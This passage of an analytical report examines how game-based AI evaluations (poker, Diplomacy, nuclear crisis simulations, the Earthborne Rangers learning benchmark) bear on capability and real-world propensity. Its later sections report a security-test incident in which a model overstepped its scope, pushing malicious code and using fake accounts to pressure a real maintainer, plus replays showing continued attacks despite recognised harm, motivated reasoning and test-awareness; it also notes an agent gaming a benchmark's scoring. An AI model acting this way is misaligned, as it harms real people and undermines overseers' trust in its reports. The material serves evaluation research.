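Poker's forced bets give some reason to think that the defensive style itself was costly. The two bets are usually one big blind and half a big blind, so a player who always folds in a six-player game loses 1.5 big blinds every six hands, or 25 per hundred hands. A program that waits for excellent cards has to win this money back with the few hands it plays.

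But the ranking can't show that the losing programs would have done better by attacking. A stronger model probably writes better code in every respect. Its program may estimate the odds more accurately, which would let it safely bet more often. A program that contains errors may also fold whenever it fails to reach a decision, which would look like a defensive style. And aggression without judgement can lose heavily in poker. In Provost and colleagues' two-player test, a script that bet everything on every hand lost almost six times as much as one that always folded.

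One more experiment on the benchmark could test whether a defensive program is too cautious. The evaluator would let the program bet with weaker hands and change nothing else. If it then won more money, its original betting threshold was too cautious for those opponents. The evaluator should try several thresholds, because the best one may lie between the original and a very aggressive one.

### Passive play in Diplomacy

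Every's Diplomacy experiment comes closer to changing only the style of play, because the team rewrote the instructions and kept the same model. As the instructions became more aggressive, Mistral-Small ordered fewer units to hold, and more of its moves succeeded.

The rules give a good reason to call the early play too passive. The board has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. A unit that holds its position can't capture a centre, so a model that orders most of its units to hold is unlikely to win unless its opponents collapse.

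A particular hold order may not have been a mistake, because the unit may be guarding a centre that an enemy could take if it moved. The rise in successful moves doesn't show that holding was a mistake either, because a successful move into an empty region may gain nothing. The most useful measure would be the number of centres the model controls at the end of the game.

For that comparison, the evaluator should change only one player's instructions at a time. The number of centres is fixed, so if all seven players become more aggressive, their average result can't improve once they have captured every centre. The evaluator should also have the model play each country under both sets of instructions, since some countries are easier to defend than others. These games would show whether the aggressive instructions work against passive opponents, and a second set could test them against aggressive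 ones.

### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's nuclear crisis simulations raise the opposite concern, that models are too ready to use force. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model sent its opponent a signal and chose an action from a long scale, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

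These results show a strong tendency to escalate in this set-up. They would show misplaced aggression only if restraint had been the better strategy, and the outcomes of the games suggest it often wasn't. Success depended on territory. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost them. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply towards the end and won most of them.

This doesn't prove that escalation was correct, because GPT-5.2 played only a few games against two opponents that were quick to escalate. Payne did not calculate an equilibrium, which would be very hard in a game with so many actions and written messages. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, so a threat that seemed strong may have made the player's position worse.

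The answer also depends on how bad a nuclear war is supposed to be. Suppose a win is worth one point, an ordinary defeat zero, and mutual destruction −C. Restraint wins 20% of the time. Escalation wins 60% of the time but leads to mutual destruction 10% of the time. Escalation is better when

0.6 − 0.1C > 0.2,

which means when C is less than 4. If the game treats destruction as just another defeat, C is zero and a player who wants to win should escalate. A real government would put C far above 4, so the same choice would be a terrible mistake. A model that escalates may be reckless, or it may be playing for points in what it takes to be a game.

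An evaluator could separate these explanations with two matched scripted opponents. One would withdraw whenever the model did, and the other would respond to a withdrawal by taking more territory. The instructions would state the value of every outcome, including mutual destruction, and the evaluator would set those values so that restraint scores better against the first opponent and escalation scores better against the second. A model that used nuclear weapons against both would be too aggressive, and one that never used force would be too cautious, at least by the game's scoring.

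### Which findings support a verdict

Misplaced aggression is easiest to establish in small games such as Kuhn poker, where Gemma habitually bets with the Queen. If the first player does this against an equilibrium opponent, the bet wins one chip when the opponent folds a Jack and loses two when the opponent calls with a King, for an average loss of half a chip. Checking loses only a third of a chip on average. The bet therefore has a regret of one sixth of a chip, even though it looks like a success when the opponent folds.

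| Finding | What is known about the better strategy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's older models cooperated in about 96% of moves in very short prisoner's dilemma games | The payoffs favour defecting against opponents that start by cooperating | Misplaced caution |
| Mistral-Small ordered many of its units to hold in Diplomacy | A player has to capture centres to win, but the value of each order is unknown | Probably misplaced caution overall |
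| Gemma bet with the Queen in Kuhn poker | An exact equilibrium shows that checking is better | Misplaced aggression |
| Language models died late in Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty | Strong programs also lose most often at the end | Cannot say from the late deaths alone |
| The best models' win rate in Slay the Spire fell from 98% to 20% | Amber Eye wins about 90% at the harder setting with one character | Poor play, but its direction is unknown |
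| The Defect network lost 241 runs to the final bosses | Most positions were winnable for a solver that knew the future | Cannot say |
| Lower-ranked models wrote more defensive poker programs | Nobody varied the style and kept the rest of the program the same | Cannot say |
| Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games | The restrained model often lost, and the answer depends on the cost of nuclear war | Cannot say |

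## What a game result says about behaviour outside the game

Evaluators use games to draw conclusions about what a model can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity). Both kinds of conclusion are harder to defend outside the game, because an ability may depend on the tools the harness provided, and a tendency may depend on the model detecting that the situation is only a game.

### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

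A model that wins under fair conditions has the ability that winning requires. Conditions are fair if the model hadn't seen the solution, chose its own moves, and played enough games to rule out luck. A model that has the ability can still fail because of lost notes, misread rules or token limits.

The harness alone can make a large difference to a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the higher-scoring run cost $19,000 and the lower-scoring one $26,000, so a smaller budget doesn't explain the lower score.

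### Earthborne Rangers in July 2026

Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses the card game Earthborne Rangers to test whether models learn from experience. The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete objectives. The test covers the first five in-game days, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours. Models can consult the rules, the cards and a map, and can keep notes from one playthrough to the next.

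Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, gives the first results. Each agent played 10 or 30 times in a row, and only the last fifth of its playthroughs counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same after 30 playthroughs as at the start, far below one expert player's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because their scores were higher from the start.

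Their main tactical weakness was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit the formula 24/(1 + f) for the number of rounds in a day, where a 24-card deck loses one card a round in normal play and f more to fatigue. Cutting fatigue from 2.1 to 0.6 cards a round would nearly double the time available for objectives.

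Epoch AI describes the agents as often reckless, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue. The expert's results suggest the aggression was misplaced, although nobody replayed the decisions to check. Low fatigue isn't always a sign of skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro had very little fatigue in playthroughs 21 to 24 because it was ending each one as fast as it could to reach the playthroughs that counted.

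Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. But Epoch AI later wrote a guide with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions, which helped more. This suggests the first gain was small partly because of the guide itself.

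### How Epoch AI changed the test

During a long run, the harness replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the timing of compaction can greatly affect scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with compaction at 250,000 tokens than with compaction near the limit of what it could read, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower at 250,000 tokens. These differences equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as much as models gained from the first strategy guide. The July test used 250,000 tokens, the better setting for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so compaction timing doesn't explain their flat scores.

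On 27 July, Epoch AI also stopped averaging the last fifth of the playthroughs and began counting the better of the final two. This raises scores even if play stays the same, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two objectives, the better of two playthroughs averages 1.1 objectives above the mean.

A more useful change was to measure what a model gained from practice separately from what it could do at the start. Epoch AI ran each model again with only two playthroughs, both scored, and told it to do as well as possible immediately. The learning score is the result of the long run minus the result of the short one.

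Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found no particular flaws in the game tasks. It was more critical of the test of learning, which it said "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in place, so the auditors suggested requiring agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

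Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different claims. The test shows how well a model learns in an ordinary set-up, whereas adding forced reorganisation would bring it closer to showing how well the model can learn.

### Comparing models with people

The July comparison relied on one expert's memory of a recent playthrough. Epoch AI then recruited 15 people with varying experience from its staff's personal and professional networks. They used nearly the same text interface as the models and, like the models, had up to ten playthroughs. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour, with bonuses for completing at least 10 or 15 objectives. Two people dropped out, and Epoch AI excluded their results, which would make the human average too high if those two left because they were doing badly. The best score by any person so far is 21 out of 21.

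A person can play a game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI measured learning differently in humans than in models. It compared each person's best score in the first two playthroughs with their best in the two that counted. People knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, so they may have tried less hard to reach objectives, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch AI reviewed the records and found no sign that anyone had wasted the early playthroughs. Still, a small difference between human and model learning scores could come from the difference in method.

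### Later models learned

Epoch AI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts. It did so by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travel. The best human participant had used the same card. Finding that strategy is an achievement, since earlier models also had the card and never fully exploited it. But the perfect scores don't show that Astra had learned to manage fatigue. Epoch AI banned the card in September and checked several other models, whose scores hardly changed without it.

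The learning scores are better evidence of improvement. At the time of the July audit, they were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting by playing ten times instead of two, and other leading models had gained two to three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou later identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

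These results come from newer models, so they don't show that the July finding was wrong. That finding was good evidence that the models available then, with that harness, did not get better through repeated play, and the near-zero learning scores support it. Anyone planning to have one of those models learn an unfamiliar job by taking notes had reason to test it carefully first.

The result was much weaker evidence about why the models failed. Epoch AI interpreted it as a sign that AI systems remain fairly limited by what their training covers. That may be true, but Epoch AI later attributed the low learning scores to poor note-taking, which could hold a model back in a familiar game too. The result also couldn't show that language models in general are unable to learn from practice. Epoch AI had warned that better elicitation might change the result, and newer models did improve within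 months.

### What happens when developers train on games

Epoch AI thought focused training could probably raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and similar games. Such training would make the scores less useful as evidence about other unfamiliar tasks, because a good result might only show that the model knows the game.

Training a model on Earthborne Rangers wouldn't necessarily raise its learning score, because it would improve the model's result in the short run as well as the long one. The score could even fall, since a model that already completes 18 objectives can gain only three more. But a developer could also raise the score by training a model to take good notes while playing many board games. That skill would be real, but it might not extend beyond board games.

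An evaluator can test how far an improvement extends by giving the model three tasks before and after training: the original game, a new game with different rules, and a non-game task that needs the same ability. If the ability is learning from practice, the non-game task could be a series of bookkeeping jobs with unfamiliar conventions and feedback after each. If only the score on the original game rises, that game is no longer a good proxy for the ability.

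### Whether a game score adds to what we already know

A game score may predict performance at work only because both reflect general ability. As a first check, Epoch AI plots EBR-bench scores against its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model above the trend line plays Earthborne Rangers better than expected from its general ability. The next step is to test whether such models also do better than expected at work.

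A partial correlation answers this by removing the effect of general ability. Let r<sub>gw</sub> be the correlation between game scores and work performance across models, r<sub>ga</sub> the correlation between game scores and general ability, and r<sub>wa</sub> the correlation between work performance and general ability. The partial correlation is

r = (r<sub>gw</sub> − r<sub>ga</sub>r<sub>wa</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>ga</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>wa</sub>²)).

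Suppose r<sub>ga</sub> is 0.9 and r<sub>wa</sub> is 0.8. If the correlation between the game and work is 0.72, the partial correlation is zero, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the game adds nothing despite the high correlation. If the correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation would be about 0.5, and the game would be worth running.

A study needs about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5. It needs more if many of them are versions of the same model, because those don't provide independent evidence. The general index also has to exclude the game itself.

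GENSTRAT's prediction result passed a check of this kind, but it predicted performance in other games, not at work. Epoch AI has tested some of the same models on both a game and work tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that a model that does well at Slay the Spire may be better prepared for computer-based work, because playing requires it to operate the game on screen for long stretches. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the easiest setting. It also roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

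None of the six models tested could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards, and they were weakest on open-ended tasks such as designing informative experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two newer ones in the title, also fell short of the standard for an employee.

A near-perfect game score therefore doesn't guarantee adequate work. Game scores might still help predict which model will do the work best, but six models are too few to tell. If their game and work scores correlated at 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.95.

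Controlling for a single overall score may also be too crude. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164, but Fable leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. An evaluator testing whether a game predicts programming performance should therefore control for the software engineering score as well.

### Lying in Werewolf and attacking in a war game

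A model's propensities outside a game are harder to infer from its play, because games allow conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. Werewolf players accept that others may lie, and a werewolf who tells the truth lets down its team. A good bluff in poker doesn't suggest that the player is dishonest outside the game. The models that ordered nuclear strikes in Payne's crises were also playing a part in a story with no real victims. On this view, a model that lies or attacks in a game shows that it can follow the rules and pursue the stated goal.

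This defence works only if the model can tell when it is playing a game and would behave differently if it knew it wasn't. A model might mistake a real situation for a simulated one, or recognise that the situation is real and still act as it did in the game.

Rewarding a model for winning at Werewolf could also make it more willing to lie in general, even if the developer wants it to lie only when the rules allow it. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, models trained to use tools more readily also did so on other benchmarks, which makes this plausible, but the experiment used small models and did not involve deception.

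A model that fools skilled opponents in Werewolf has shown some ability to deceive. Even if it doesn't habitually deceive outside the game, someone could instruct it to use that ability there.

### When a model takes real people for part of the exercise

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge. This is a common security competition in which players break into a practice network to retrieve hidden data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

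In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The set-up made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which is why Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Cyber Daily adds that AISI had misconfigured the challenge so that it had no apparent solution, and hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people. These facts help to explain why the model looked for an unusual approach, but not why it treated a stranger as part of the exercise.

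A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation because its testers have made the same mistake. Anthropic found four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

### What changed when the model learned that the target was real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to test whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the target was simulated. They started just before the model submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits to the summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. The model could then continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its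 actions so that nothing reached the real internet. The researchers also asked the model directly whether the attack would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

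The prohibition clearly had a large effect, but the researchers could detect none from the information about harm. A model that stops when told to may not stop when it only learns that someone will get hurt, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model treats real stakes has to test the instructions and the facts separately.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

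Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It gave more invalid reasons like this than less capable Claude models did, and all of these reasons supported the view that the target was simulated.

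A simpler explanation for some of the attacks may be that the model never considered whether they could cause real harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. A direct question makes a model consider the issue, but it may never come up during a long task. Evaluators could test this by having the model answer the question and then continue the same task. If it then stops attacking, inattention was probably part of the cause.

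The replay is a limited test of real stakes because it was itself a simulation, and a model that noticed this would have had some reason to treat the target as simulated. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out for this reason. They also tested only cybersecurity tasks, so the result gives little direct evidence about whether a model that attacks in a war game would attack elsewhere. But it does undermine the assumption that a model will behave differently once it has good evidence that the stakes are real.

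### Why realistic tests can disagree too

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. OpenAI has its own test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, with results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two models took both tests:

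| Model | Exceeded its scope in OpenAI's test | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 32% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but much less safe in AISI's. The tests count different acts, and in 89% of its AISI runs Astra's output stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. If two realistic tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, a war game is even less likely to establish how a model behaves at work.

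A low rate can also have more than one explanation. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they usually cited a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. Most other models usually reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task.

Models may also behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks a model's conduct, in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models attacked far less but mentioned this possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

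### Testing for carry-over directly

An evaluator could compare the same decision in three settings. The first is an ordinary war game. The second uses the same rules and payoffs, but the prompt states that the orders control real equipment, although they go only to a simulator. The third is a realistic task with a similar temptation, such as a negotiation in which a false statement would win a better deal. Each setting needs matched pairs. The evaluator should also ask a separate copy of the model whether it thinks the situation is real.

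If the model believes the second setting is real and attacks only in the first, that supports the view that it was playing a part. If it attacks in both, its behaviour in the game is at least a warning. The third setting is still needed because the model might respond to the word "real" in a war game but miss less obvious signs in an office task. Running the test on many models would show whether those that attack most in the game also behave worst in the realistic task.

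To find out whether training on Werewolf makes a model less honest, a developer would need to train one copy of the model on Werewolf and another, for equally long, on a game without lying. The second copy is needed because any further training might change how honest a model is. Both copies would then do ordinary tasks in which a lie would help. Detecting a small difference in how often they lie would take hundreds of tasks per copy.

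### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Commonest overreach |
|---|---|---|
| The model has an ability | Success in enough games, without prior solutions or outside help | Assuming that it has the ability in every setting |
| The model lacks an ability | Failure with several harnesses, memory settings and guides, in a game that people can play through the same interface | Treating one poor set-up as the model's limit |
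| The model learns from practice | A higher score after a long run than after a short one, repeated in a new game | Counting a better first attempt as learning |
| The game score predicts performance at work | Both scores for about 30 models or more, with general ability controlled for | Pointing to one model that does well at both |
| The model is too aggressive or too cautious | Matched pairs with a confirmed better move, in several wordings | Counting attacks without checking whether they were mistakes |
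| The model is dishonest | Lies to people who haven't agreed to a game that allows lying | Citing its bluffs in Werewolf or poker |
| The model attacks only because it knows it is playing | The same decision with stakes said to be real, and a separate check of what the model believes | Accepting the model's own statement that it would stop |
| The model will show restraint in real use | Realistic tasks in which a harmful act is possible and useful, and the model doesn't suspect a test | Treating a low rate of attacks in one test as proof of safety |
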